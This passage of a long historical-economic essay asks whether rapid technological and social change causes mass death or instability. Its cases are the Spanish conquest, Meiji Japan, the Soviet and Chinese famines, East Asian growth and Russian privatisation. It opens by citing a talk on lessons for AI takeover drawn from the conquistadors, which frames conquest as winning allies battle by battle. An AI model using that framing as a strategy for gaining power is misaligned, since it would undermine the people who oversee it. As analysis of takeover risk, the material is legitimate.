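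Kokotajlo answers this in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which describes conquest as a "diplomatic process" in which each victory wins allies for the next battle, so the conquerors never have to be stronger than everyone else combined. But this works only if the outsiders end up in charge of their allies, and the Spaniards' superior equipment probably helps explain why they did.

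*Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) argues that technology helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs. Spanish crossbows and guns pierced cotton armour, while steel armour stopped most arrows. In several weeks of fighting on open ground in 1520, Cortés lost one man. His horsemen burned villages that resisted, so joining him was often the safer choice. Many allies left after one serious Spanish defeat, and by Cortés's account they returned just after a ship had delivered more powder and crossbows. He was writing to impress his king, so he may have made the sequence neater than it was. Kokotajlo thinks that such accounts exaggerate the value of armour, since many Spaniards swapped theirs for Aztec cotton and the Spanish came close to destruction several times. But the Spanish technological advantage wasn't small if we include ships. Ten ships brought men and supplies between mid-1520 and early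 1521, and the Aztecs could not stop them or send a fleet to Spain.

The defenders learned quickly. Aztec warriors made extra-long spears to use against horses and steered their canoes in zigzags to spoil the gunners' aim. When they captured a cannon, they had neither the ammunition nor the training to fire it, so they sank it in the lake. The Incas had more time to adapt and made more progress. Dyck reports that they captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. In the great revolt of 1536 they wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake their capital, and the last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

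A slower invasion would have given both empires more time to adapt, but most of all they lacked a supplier of weapons. Māori could buy muskets from passing traders, whereas the Aztecs could get guns only from the people they were fighting. A delay would also have done little against smallpox unless it had lasted until vaccination arrived, almost three centuries later. It might still have helped survivors recover, because conquest and forced labour made the epidemics deadlier.

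### Meiji Japan

Townsend quotes a suggestion that, with better luck, the Aztecs might have had their own version of Japan's Meiji era, but finds it impossible to believe. In 1853, American warships arrived in Japan to demand that the country open its ports. Western powers then imposed treaties that capped Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. The Meiji era began in 1868, when samurai from the south-west overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, in the name of the young Emperor Meiji.

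The new government imported technology as fast as it could. It sent many of its leaders on a tour of America and Europe from 1871 to 1873, and hired foreign engineers and teachers until Japanese graduates could replace them. It opened its first railway in 1872 and began conscripting a modern army in 1873. By 1900 Japan had about 6,000 kilometres of track. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its legal privileges there, and in 1911 Japan regained full control of its tariffs.

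Japan started with advantages that the Aztecs lacked. It had made guns since the 1540s, and its scholars had long studied Western science from Dutch books. Smallpox had killed perhaps a quarter or more of Japan's people in the 730s and then become a familiar disease, so foreign ships could not set off a comparable smallpox epidemic in the 1850s.

The change still had victims. More than 8,000 people died in the civil war of 1868–69. The government then dismantled the samurai class within a few years. It abolished their domains in 1871 and opened the army to commoners. In 1876 it banned samurai from wearing swords and converted their hereditary stipends into bonds that paid much less. Samurai rebelled in Saga in 1874 and in three more places in 1876. A far larger rebellion in Satsuma in 1877 killed at least 12,000 people. Farmers rioted against conscription and against a new land tax, which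 they had to pay in cash even after a bad harvest. Cholera, which had come with foreign trade, killed over 100,000 people in 1879 alone.

Speed probably contributed to the rebellions. If the government had phased out stipends over thirty years, many samurai could have kept their incomes for life. But stipends consumed about a third of its revenue, which it wanted to spend on soldiers and railways, and its leaders feared that a weak Japan would become a colony. That fear was reasonable, though colonization was not certain. Siam, now Thailand, reformed more slowly and also stayed independent, but it had to cede territory to France and Britain.

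The rebellions killed a far smaller share of the population than the Musket Wars did. The fighting in 1877 killed about 0.03 per cent of Japan's roughly 35 million people. Japan's success also harmed Koreans. In 1876, only 23 years after the American warships appeared, Japan used warships of its own to force an unequal treaty on Korea, and in 1910 it annexed the country.

### Speed or unequal possession?

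The four cases differed in who set the pace, in who else had the technology and in what came with it.

| Case | Who controlled the pace | Did rivals gain it at the same time? | What else arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muskets, New Zealand | Traders and competing tribes | No, but most mainland tribes caught up within about 15 years | Potatoes, diseases, missionaries |
| Steel axes, Cape York | Mainly missionaries | Women and young men often got them before older men | Mission life, other European goods |
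| Steel, guns and horses, Mexico and Peru | The invaders | No, except for what defenders captured | Smallpox, foreign rule |
| Western industry and arms, Japan | The Japanese government, under foreign threat | Western powers already had them, and both sides in the civil war bought modern rifles | Unequal treaties, cholera |

Japan benefited from controlling the pace of change, but only because one government could decide for the whole country. Each Māori tribe also chose how many muskets to buy, but none could safely wait while its neighbours armed. It therefore made sense for each tribe to buy quickly, even though the result was disastrous for Māori as a whole.

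In these cases, mass killing and conquest were more closely tied to one side having a technology the other lacked than to the speed of change. Japan changed as fast as anyone but lost only a tiny share of its people to war. The Moriori were killed or enslaved because their attackers had guns and they did not, even though muskets had been in New Zealand for thirty years. Deaths from disease had a separate cause, and depended mostly on whether people had been exposed to the germ before. Speed better explains milder harms, such as the ruin of the samurai.

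Equal possession of muskets didn't guarantee peace, and a later section explains formally why a coming shift in power can provoke a war. But when one side arms first, slowing both sides down can prolong the imbalance. Suppose one tribe has its muskets in 1820 and its neighbour in 1830. If both had armed at half the pace, counting from 1810, they would have finished in 1830 and 1850, and the neighbour would have been outgunned for twenty years instead of ten. The neighbour would have been safer if the first tribe alone had armed later, or if traders had reached the neighbour sooner.

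## Why did some very fast transitions kill millions while others did not?

Meiji Japan's government chose a fast pace of change, and only a tiny share of its people died in the fighting that followed. The Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao also chose rapid change. They took grain and workers from the countryside to build industry, and each caused a famine that killed millions. South Korea, Taiwan and China after 1978 changed very fast too, but people there lived longer as their countries grew richer.

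### The Soviet famine

Stalin's government planned to pay for new factories with grain, which it could feed to industrial workers or sell abroad. In late 1929 it began forcing peasants off their family farms and into large collective ones, where officials could take the harvest more easily. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 per cent of rural households lived on collective farms (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024, *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*).

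The harvest of 1931 was poor and news of starvation reached Moscow, but the government took almost as much grain from Ukraine as it had the year before. Hungry peasants ate their seed grain, which helped make the next harvest worse. Ukraine's grain output fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. The government then reduced its demands but still took 4.2 million tonnes, which left rural Ukrainians with about 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day when they needed nearly 0.8. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving.

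Estimates of deaths across the Soviet Union range from 5 to 10.8 million, including 2.6 to 3.9 million in Ukraine and 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan.

Even the harvest of 1932 could have fed Ukraine. Markevich and colleagues calculate that it came to 0.79 kilograms a day per person, including city residents, compared with about a kilogram in the other republics. Collectivisation probably caused much of the fall in output too. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*, a post on a research blog, reports Naumenko's finding that weather doesn't predict where Ukrainian harvests fell. It adds that districts that were more collectivised had more famine deaths than others with similar land and weather. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft give bad weather a larger role.

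A slower programme might have protected the harvest, because it would have disrupted fewer farms at once. But the famine also depended on whose grain the government took. Markevich's team found that, among provinces with similar harvests, the government took more grain from those with more ethnic Ukrainians, and more people died there. If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, famine deaths in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus would have been 77 per cent lower. That figure is rough, since it comes from a regression on 19 provinces. Still, the bias already appears in grain targets that planners published in 1928, before forced collectivisation began, so it could have shaped a slower programme too.

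Ignorance was not the main problem either, because the government published inflated harvest figures but kept more candid ones for its top officials. It had also seen grain seizures during the civil war contribute to a famine that killed about five million people in 1921. Lenin retreated that time and let peasants sell their grain again. In 1932 Stalin blamed the shortages on sabotage and, as punishment, took other food from villages that missed their grain quotas.

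### How the Great Leap Forward became a famine

China's Communists collectivised farming in stages from 1953, and grain output rose nearly every year up to 1957. But Mao lost patience, and on 1 January 1958 the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called on the country to catch up with Britain in fifteen years. The Great Leap Forward then began.

*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) traces how the rush led to hunger. The government sent farm workers to factories, dams and backyard iron furnaces, which cut the agricultural workforce by 38 million, or about a fifth, in one year. Some of the 1958 crop rotted because too few people were left to harvest it. Officials were convinced that the large new communes had solved the food problem, so they also encouraged farmers to plant less grain. By 1959 the area sown had fallen by more than 13 per cent.

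Local officials meanwhile competed to report miraculous yields. China had grown 195 million tonnes of grain in 1957, and the forecast for 1958 reached 525 million. The government first announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes and eventually revised the figure to 200 million. It based grain quotas on the false reports. In Guangshan county in Henan, the harvest was about 88,000 tonnes, but officials claimed 239,000 and set the levy at 75,500. Nationally, the state took 46 million tonnes in 1957 and 64 million in 1959, although the 1959 harvest was 15 per cent smaller than the 1958 harvest. It also nearly doubled grain exports. The grain left in the countryside fell from 273 to 193 kilograms per person.

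Hunger then reduced the next harvest. In An and colleagues' model, a farm worker's strength *h* in year *t* is

hₜ = δhₜ₋₁ + cₜ

where *c* is the food eaten that year and δ is the share of last year's strength that remains. The harvest depends on the number of workers, their strength and the productivity of the land. Suppose that planners believe collective farming has raised productivity by 40 per cent when it has actually lowered it by 5 per cent. They move workers to industry and take more grain. The next year they discover the mistake and send workers back, but the harvest falls again because the people in the fields are weak.

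In the model, the collapse is much deeper if the planners are also in more of a hurry, meaning they care less about future output, and deeper and longer still if they take another year to notice the mistake. Haste and slow correction therefore worsen each other's effects. Real output fell by another 16 per cent in 1960.

An and colleagues attributed over 80 per cent of the fall in output to excessive grain collection and the diversion of workers and land, and about 16 per cent to weather. The published version, Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward*, lowered the policies' share to 61 per cent. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million, and many historians use about 30 million.

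### Why did the best farming provinces suffer most?

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that provinces that grew more grain per person had more deaths. They calculated that after the 1959 grain collections, the countryside still had enough grain for about 2,300 calories per person per day, more than the roughly 1,900 needed for heavy farm work and healthy children. Other estimates of China's food supply are considerably lower. But if Meng and colleagues are roughly right, millions starved because some places had far too little grain while others had enough.

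Their explanation is that the government fixed each area's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took nearly everything above what it thought people there needed. Suppose people each need 200 kilograms of grain a year. The government expects a fertile province to grow 300 per person and a poor one 220, so it sets their quotas at 100 and 20 per person. If both harvests fall by a fifth, the fertile province grows 240 and keeps 140, while the poor one grows 176 and keeps 156. People in the fertile province end up hungrier because the government planned to take more from them.

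Checking a harvest often took officials more than a year, so quotas usually reflected conditions two or more years earlier. Meng and colleagues estimate that this inflexibility accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. After the famine the government kept much the same system but cut its share of the crop from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. Mistakes in the quotas then left people with less food instead of none, and China had no further famine.

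Fear made officials' reports less accurate. In 1957 the party had purged hundreds of thousands of supposed "rightists", many of them local officials who had criticised its policies. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compares about 1,400 counties and finds that officials exaggerated harvests more and collected more grain where the purge had been harsher. The measured effect on deaths is modest. The predicted death rate in a famine year is 26 per thousand in a county with 55 purge victims and 28 per thousand in one with 226. Official censorship of purge records may hide part of the effect.

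The grain targets had a larger effect. Beginning in 1958, the central government set grain yield targets for most counties based on their location. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties near the boundaries between zones with different targets, since neighbouring counties are likely to have had similar land and weather. A target one standard deviation higher added 18 deaths per thousand people in 1960. This is the best evidence from within China that a faster forced pace killed more people. Kasahara and Li, whose work includes *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2019), studied the grain collections and estimated, as quoted by He and Wu, that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 27 per cent lower under the grain policy of 1957.

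Research on officials' ambitions is less reliable. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, an influential 2011 article by James Kung and Shuo Chen, linked the famine to provincial leaders' hopes of promotion. In a 2023 notice, the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned that errors may make its core findings unreliable. Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) used a different design and again found that leaders just below the top rank collected more grain.

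China's leaders had one clear chance to correct course in July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap at a party meeting. Mao dismissed him, and that autumn's grain collection went ahead. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960. The government began a systematic response only that summer, and it didn't send large amounts of grain back to the villages until 1961. A delay of a year or two in adapting would be short for most social problems, but people without food die within months.

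### Fast growth in East Asia

South Korea, Taiwan and post-1978 China sustained some of the fastest economic growth on record, and life expectancy in each rose by at least ten years.

| Place and period | Growth in income per head | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1960–95 | 6 to 7 per cent a year | From about 55 to over 70 |
| Taiwan, 1960–90 | Nearly 7 per cent a year | From about 64 to 74 |
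| China, 1978–2018 | About 8.5 per cent a year, official figures | From about 66 to 77 |

Economic growth was only one reason Chinese people came to live longer. Life expectancy had already risen by more than twenty years between 1950 and 1978, despite the famine, largely because of vaccination, cleaner water and basic village health care. In the 1980s, official life expectancy rose by less than one year despite the economic boom. The collective farms had paid for village health insurance, and most of that insurance ended when the farms were broken up.

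South Korean and Taiwanese farmers had received their own land in the reforms of the late 1940s and early 1950s. Taiwan's government sold them fertiliser only in exchange for rice, at a rate that favoured the state, but farmers kept what was left, so they had a reason to grow more. Both countries could also import food if a harvest failed.

These transitions had victims too. Taiwan's rulers kept the island under martial law until 1987, and South Korea's government jailed union organisers. In 1980 South Korean soldiers in the city of Gwangju killed around two hundred people by official counts, and perhaps many more. The authorities in Seoul cleared whole neighbourhoods of poor families before the 1988 Olympics, and China moved more than 1.2 million people to build the Three Gorges Dam. Chinese troops killed hundreds or possibly thousands of protesters in Beijing in 1989.

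Air pollution has probably killed far more people than any of these episodes. The Global Burden of Disease project estimates that by the 2010s it was causing about a million early deaths a year in China. At that rate, pollution would match the lowest estimate of the famine's death toll in less than twenty years, although it mostly kills older people, who lose fewer years of life. Slower growth would not obviously have helped. Most of this harm is a state risk, so if a country had taken twice as long to afford filters and cleaner fuel, its people would have breathed coal smoke for longer.

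### Trials in a few places first

China dismantled collective farming almost as fast as it had created it. In late 1978 farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province that had suffered terribly in the famine, secretly divided their collective's land among households. Each family would deliver its share of the state quota and keep the rest of its harvest. Provincial leaders allowed similar experiments while national policy still prohibited them in most places. After good harvests, Beijing permitted household farming in poor areas in 1980 and endorsed it more widely in 1982. The share of farming teams using it rose from about 1 per cent in 1979 to 98 per cent in 1983.

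National grain output rose from 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984. The economist Justin Lin attributed nearly half of the growth in crop output to household farming, and higher state prices for grain also helped.

The government opened the economy to foreign investors in a similar way, starting with four special economic zones in 1980 and adding fourteen coastal cities in 1984. According to the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, central leaders usually let a few places depart from national rules, send people to inspect the results, and then revise, extend or drop the policy.

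A local trial also limits the harm from failure. If a new farming method cuts the harvest by a fifth in one county, the government can bring in grain from elsewhere, but if every county has adopted the method, none will have grain to spare. Trying a change locally first doesn't have to slow it down much. The trials of household farming delayed national adoption by only a few years.

But trials work only if people report the results honestly. The Great Leap had model communes that claimed enormous yields, and within months of the first ones, almost all of China's peasants belonged to a commune. Later trials had subtler problems. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined more than 600 policy trials since 1980 and found that over 80 per cent took place in areas that were better off than average. Local officials also put extra effort into making the trials succeed, so the policies often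 did less well elsewhere.

The Chinese government was less cautious with the one-child policy, which it imposed on most of the country in around 1980. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, many of them against their will.

### Did rapid privatisation kill Russian men?

When Communist rule ended in Europe, governments privatised their state-owned companies at very different speeds, which makes this the nearest thing to a direct test of fast against gradual reform. Privatisation also coincided with a health disaster. Russian men's life expectancy fell from about 65 years in 1987 to under 58 in 1994, and by one estimate the former Soviet countries had seven million extra premature deaths between 1990 and 1995.

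*Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) analysed death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. It defined mass privatisation as the transfer of at least a quarter of a country's large state enterprises to private owners within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for changes in income, price and trade reforms, and initial conditions, the study found that mass privatisation raised men's death rates by 12.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7). It suggested job losses as one cause, since mass privatisation was associated with a 56 per cent rise in male unemployment. There was no significant effect on death rates in countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a social organisation such as a church or union.

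Critics sharply disputed the link between mass privatisation and higher mortality. A letter in *The Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), pointed out that the link appears in the former Soviet Union but not in central and eastern Europe. In *Did Post-communist Privatization Increase Mortality?*, Earle and Gehlbach (2011) made three changes to the analysis: they recalculated which countries counted as mass privatisers, allowed a short delay before the policy affected deaths, and let each country have its own long-term mortality trend. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, any one of these changes greatly weakened the link, and any two removed or reversed it. Earle and Gehlbach also found no effect when they compared regions within Russia. *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (Gerry, Mickiewicz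 and Nikoloski, 2010) questioned the result using the same data. Gerry also complained to the broadcaster RFE/RL that the original study had not allowed for illness caused by pollution under communism.

Individual countries don't settle whether mass privatisation raised death rates. As the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* notes, Poland went through "shock therapy" without Russia's rise in deaths. Critics often cite it, but it is not a case of mass privatisation, because it freed prices quickly and sold its large companies slowly. The Czech Republic is a better counterexample, because it privatised quickly with vouchers and its people lived longer. Belarus privatised very little, yet its men lost about four years of life expectancy in the 1990s.

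Alcohol is another explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev restricted its sale in 1985, and Soviet death rates fell. They rose again when the campaign collapsed in the late 1980s. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller found that deaths later rose more in the Russian regions where the campaign had saved more lives, and concluded that its end explains a large part of the crisis. Some of the men who died in 1994 would probably have died earlier without the campaign.

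The strongest evidence for harm comes from Russian towns that depended on one employer. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compares ten towns where the main company had transferred at least 90 per cent of its shares within two years with ten matched towns where it had transferred less than half. The towns had been similar in 1991 in size, death rates, health care and several other respects. Because Russia had no suitable records, interviewers asked nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6 per cent of the men died in the towns that privatised fast, compared with 9.3 per cent in the slow ones. Adjusted for age, education, occupation, smoking and drinking, the death rate was 13 per cent higher in the fast towns.

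The confidence interval for that figure, 1 to 26 per cent, barely excludes zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because there were only twenty towns and men in the same town shared an employer and much else. The gap was just as large between 1999 and 2006, which could mean lasting damage or some difference between the towns that the matching missed.

Job losses are unlikely to explain the gap, because 13 per cent of the men in both groups of towns were out of work in the 1990s. David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy also found no large job cuts after privatisation when they followed manufacturing firms in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, according to a column from CEPR, a network of economists. Privatised companies may have done harm in other ways, for example by closing the clinics, canteens and nurseries they had run for their workers.

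Alcohol and privatisation can be parts of the same explanation. *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* (Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues, 2024) found that the speed of privatisation helped to explain why people in some towns drank more homemade spirits and products such as aftershave. If the insecurity created by rapid reform led men to drink more, alcohol was one of the ways the reform caused deaths.

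Rapid privatisation may well have raised deaths in Russia, but the evidence is not strong enough to be sure. Even if it did, it was not the main cause of the crisis. Death rates among working-age men rose by more than half between 1990 and 1994, and a 13 per cent difference between towns that privatised quickly and those that privatised slowly can explain only a small part of that rise.

### What separated the famines from the growth

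Low starting income can't explain why some countries had famines and others didn't. Angus Maddison estimated that income per head in the Soviet Union in 1928 was about $1,400 in 1990 dollars, close to the level in Taiwan and South Korea in 1960. By his estimates, China's was only about $1,000 in 1978, when its rapid growth began. But poverty did make mistakes deadlier. Russians in 1990 were several times richer than the Soviet population of 1928, and they did not starve when their economy then shrank by about 40 per cent.

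Speed doesn't cleanly separate the transitions that killed millions from those that didn't, either. The urban share of the Soviet population rose from 18 to 33 per cent between 1926 and 1939. South Korea's rose slightly faster per year, from 28 to 57 per cent between 1960 and 1980. China abandoned collective farming about as quickly as Stalin had imposed it, and harvests grew. But the Great Leap moved a fifth of China's farm workers out of farming in one year, which no East Asian success did, and the counties with the highest targets had the most deaths. Very fast change can therefore go well, but when change was forced, greater speed seems to have killed more people.

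The kind of coercion also mattered. South Korea, Taiwan and China after 1978 were dictatorships during most or all of their rapid growth, and they punished opponents harshly. But they let farmers keep part of what they grew. Stalin's and Mao's officials took food from people who were already hungry and stopped them from leaving to find more. Farmers who control their own grain can keep enough to eat even when the government makes a mistake, and they know about a bad harvest long before planners do.

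Coercion is much harder to separate from the inability to correct mistakes, because it helped cause that inability. Chinese officials lied about harvests partly because they had seen critics punished. The Soviet case suggests that accurate information would not have been enough, since Stalin knew about the hunger and kept taking grain. Lenin, who led the same party before Stalin, had changed course in 1921.

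Slower change would probably have saved more lives in China than in the Soviet Union. If Mao had moved those 38 million workers off the land over ten years, officials could have checked several harvests before most of the workers left, and even a badly informed government might have noticed that the grain did not exist. Extra time would have helped in Ukraine only if Stalin had been willing to use it to save lives.

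## Do fast-growing countries become politically unstable?

Stalin and Mao could crush almost anyone who objected to the pace of change. Most governments are weaker and may fall if growth upsets enough people. In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rapid growth makes countries less stable. American officials in the 1950s had mostly expected the opposite, and they sent aid to poor countries partly because they believed that poverty led to communism and that growth would bring peace.

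### Olson and Huntington

As an economy grows, some people leave their village, caste or guild for a city where they know nobody, while others get rich without gaining the status that used to go with wealth. Olson thought that both groups were inclined to cause trouble and that crowded cities made agitation easier, according to *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), a later essay in The American Interest that borrows his title.

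Olson also argued that rapid growth can make most people poorer for a time. Suppose five families each earn £10 a week. If two of them double their income and three drop to £9, average income rises by about a third, but most families are worse off. Prices may also rise faster than wages, and a country that invests more in factories has less left to consume. Even people who are gaining may be discontented if their neighbours gain more, or if their hopes have risen faster than their pay because of schools and newspapers.

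Countries new to growth also had few ways of helping the unemployed. Olson therefore advised the United States to favour slow, steady improvement over aid that would speed up an already abrupt transition. He expected his thesis to fit traditional societies best, because their institutions had rarely needed to adapt quickly.

His examples included Russia before 1917, Cuba before Castro, and Czechoslovakia, which had central Europe's best-performing economy between the wars and a very high Communist vote. These are a few chosen cases, so they prove little. Russia's revolution came in the third year of a disastrous war. The American Interest points out that West Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1945 and remained stable. It attributes stability more to clear, settled rules than to the pace of growth.

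In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington took up Olson's list of grievances and added the strength of institutions. He set out the argument as three ratios:

social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration

social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

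One explanation, though nobody can quantify it, is that social mobilisation (the spread of schooling, newspapers and city life) leads people to want more. If the economy can't satisfy them and they can't better themselves by changing jobs or moving away, they turn to politics. Well-established parties and legislatures can absorb their demands, but where these institutions are weak, people riot and soldiers seize power.

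Economic development is the denominator of the first ratio, so in this scheme growth on its own calms people. The danger comes when hopes rise faster than incomes, or when participation grows faster than institutions. Since a party system can take decades to build, a slower spread of schools and cities might be safer, but slower income growth would increase the danger.

### Unrest at different levels of income

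Both men expected middle-income countries to be less stable than either poor or rich ones. *Economic Development and Sociopolitical Destabilization* (Korotayev, Vaskin and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an instability index that combines riots, strikes, coups and other events between 1960 and 2014. It divided the data into three groups by income per head. The middle group, with $3,250 to $11,600 a year in 2011 prices, scored 18.5 per cent higher than the poor group, though the difference was only marginally significant. The rich group scored 34 per cent lower than the middle one.

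The index combines opposite trends. Coups and coup attempts become rarer as income rises, with an average score of 0.28 in the poorest of six income groups and 0.03 in the richest. Riots, strikes and demonstrations are much more common in middle-income countries than in poor ones, then decline only weakly as income rises further. Korotayev and colleagues attribute the rise in unrest partly to falling child mortality, which soon leaves a country with many more young adults. Those who move to the cities often find only badly paid work. *Economic development and revolutions* (Ustyuzhanin, Fain and Korotayev, 2026) also proposes a curved relationship between income and unarmed revolutions, but researchers broadly agree that civil wars become less likely as income rises.

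None of this tests whether the speed of growth matters, because a country with $8,000 per head counts the same whether it took fifteen years to get there or a hundred. If middle incomes are dangerous in themselves, the unrest is a state risk, and the finding favours growing quickly because the country spends less time at those incomes. Going from $3,250 to $11,600 takes 64 years at 2 per cent annual growth but only 19 at 7 per cent. But if the unrest comes from the migration and schooling that accompany growth, faster growth would concentrate the same upheaval in fewer years.

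*The impact of income on the taste for revolt*, which used survey answers from about 250,000 people, found that support for revolt falls as a country gets richer. An extra $1,600 of output per head reduced the share who supported revolt by 2.4 percentage points, or 41 per cent. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between countries, so it counts against the idea that rising incomes generally make people more rebellious.

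### Slumps and booms

In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) tested the hypothesis that rapid growth destabilises regimes and called it "simply false". They followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and counted how often democracies gave way to dictatorship in the year after incomes rose or fell. The chance was 5.2 per cent after a fall in income, 1.7 per cent after growth of less than 5 per cent, and 1.3 per cent after faster growth. Dictatorships also collapsed more often after a bad economic year.

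Poor countries, where Olson expected the most trouble, were more fragile than richer ones whether their economies grew or shrank. In democracies with incomes below $2,000 per head, the chance of collapse was about 11 per cent after income fell and 5 per cent after it grew.

There is less evidence on booms than on slumps. Only 20 of the collapses followed a year of growth and, judging by the published rates, about five of those followed growth above 5 per cent. With so few cases, the true risk after fast growth could be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 3 per cent a year. It may therefore be higher than the risk after slow growth, though it is very probably lower than after a slump.

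Many other studies count coups, which Olson excluded because they depend mainly on what happens inside the army and often leave policy unchanged. *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that poverty and previous coups both made coups more likely. Przeworski and Limongi add that coups in that study were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the wealthiest, and less likely when the economy was growing.

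*Coup Traps* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2005) examined Africa, where the average country had a 10.4 per cent chance of a coup plot in any year. Four extra percentage points of growth cut that risk by 7.5 per cent, to about 9.6 per cent. The link was statistically significant when they divided each year into five periods, but not when they used whole years or counted only attempted or successful coups. Average growth in the sample was just 0.6 per cent a year, so the result mostly concerns the difference between decline, stagnation and modest growth, and is weak evidence about booms.

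Revolutions are closer to what Olson had in mind. In 1962 James Davies argued that they are most likely when a long rise in living standards gives way to a sudden slump, because people's hopes keep rising while their incomes fall. Olson thought the two theories were compatible, since his own didn't try to predict exactly when a revolution would break out. *Income Growth and Revolutions* (Knutsen 2014) tested Davies's pattern in 150 countries between 1919 and 2003. Revolutions were more common after a boom followed by a slump, but largely because of the slump. If so, slower growth beforehand would have reduced the risk of revolution only by making the slump milder or less likely.

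### Does instability cause slow growth?

These comparisons can mislead, because instability also affects growth. If investors expect a coup, they may send their money abroad, shrinking the economy before the coup happens. The slump then looks like the cause of the coup. Fast growth can also look safer than it is, because investors prefer countries that are already stable.

*Political Instability and Economic Growth* (Alesina, Ozler and colleagues, 1992) estimated how growth and political instability affected each other in 113 countries between 1950 and 1982. Growth was lower when a government was more likely to fall. Slow growth did not clearly make changes of government more likely in general, but it did make coups more likely.

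Other researchers disagree about how much instability harms growth. Londregan and Poole found little effect of coups on later income growth. Campos and Nugent (2000), in *Who is Afraid of Political Instability?*, tested whether instability in one five-year period predicted growth in the next across 98 developing countries. They found a possible effect only in sub-Saharan Africa. They also found no sign that growth in one period affected instability in the next, which counts against both Olson and his critics.

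Kim (2014) avoided this problem by using changes in rainfall and temperature, which coup plots can't cause, to isolate changes in income that didn't come from politics. A drop in growth of 6 to 8 percentage points raised the chance of a coup attempt by 9 to 11 percentage points, compared with less than one point in ordinary estimates. The larger estimate is hard to believe. Krishnarajan's *Economic Growth and Coup Attempts* counts 232 attempts in 4,929 country-years, or about 5 per cent a year, so Kim's estimate would mean that one bad year roughly triples the risk.

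Drought may also cause unrest in other ways, for example by driving farmers into towns. A good harvest makes people richer without moving anyone off the land, so we can't use the weather to learn whether industrial growth is disruptive.

### Booms that lasted

Alesina and colleagues left open whether exceptionally fast growth in middle-income countries has different effects from ordinary growth. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) lists 83 episodes that could help answer this. An episode qualified if a country's annual growth in income per head rose by at least 2 percentage points, to 3.5 per cent or more, measured over eight years. Of the 110 countries examined, 60 had at least one such acceleration between 1957 and 1992.

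Hausmann and colleagues studied what starts economic booms and found that a change of political regime made one more likely. Indonesia's boom began in 1967, as General Suharto was taking power after the army and its allies had killed some half a million people. The boom can't have caused that upheaval, but someone who carelessly compared growth and violence in the 1960s might conclude that it did.

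Rapid growth was followed by upheaval in Pakistan but not in Botswana. Pakistan's income per head grew by 4.8 per cent a year after 1962, but much of the gain went to the western half of the country. Strikes and student protests forced out President Ayub Khan in 1969, and East Pakistan broke away in 1971 after a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. This resembles what Olson predicted, though East Pakistanis had been protesting about language and political power since before the boom. In Botswana, income per head grew by 11.7 per cent a year after 1969, and the country kept holding multi-party elections and had no coup.

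Even a full count of what followed each boom would understate the risk of instability, because of the eight-year rule. If a revolution had wrecked a country's economy four years into a boom, that boom would probably not be on the list.

### Growth without new technology

Growth in output is also a poor measure of how fast technology is changing. Hausmann and colleagues presume that oil caused most of the Middle Eastern booms, and a rise in the oil price can make a country much richer without changing how most of its people work. In Britain in the Luddites' time, by contrast, machines ruined some trades while average income grew slowly.

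The evidence therefore supports Olson's account of why people protest better than his advice to aim for slower growth. Slumps bring down democracies and probably encourage coups, so a government that deliberately slowed its economy would be taking a risk, especially in a poor country, where slow growth can easily turn into decline. But riots and demonstrations seem to become more common as poor countries develop. The cross-country studies don't settle whether this unrest is worse where people lose their trades and villages faster.

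Growth may also keep a government in power for years but help change the political system later. *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (Treisman 2011) found that faster growth makes a leader more likely to stay in power in the short run, while higher income leads to more democratic government after 10 to 20 years, mostly once the leader has fallen. Olson would have counted some of these changes as instability, but many of the people involved wanted them. In 1987, for example, after 25 years of rapid growth, South Koreans protested in the streets and won the right to elect their president.

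## Do sudden gains in destructive power lead to war or catastrophe?

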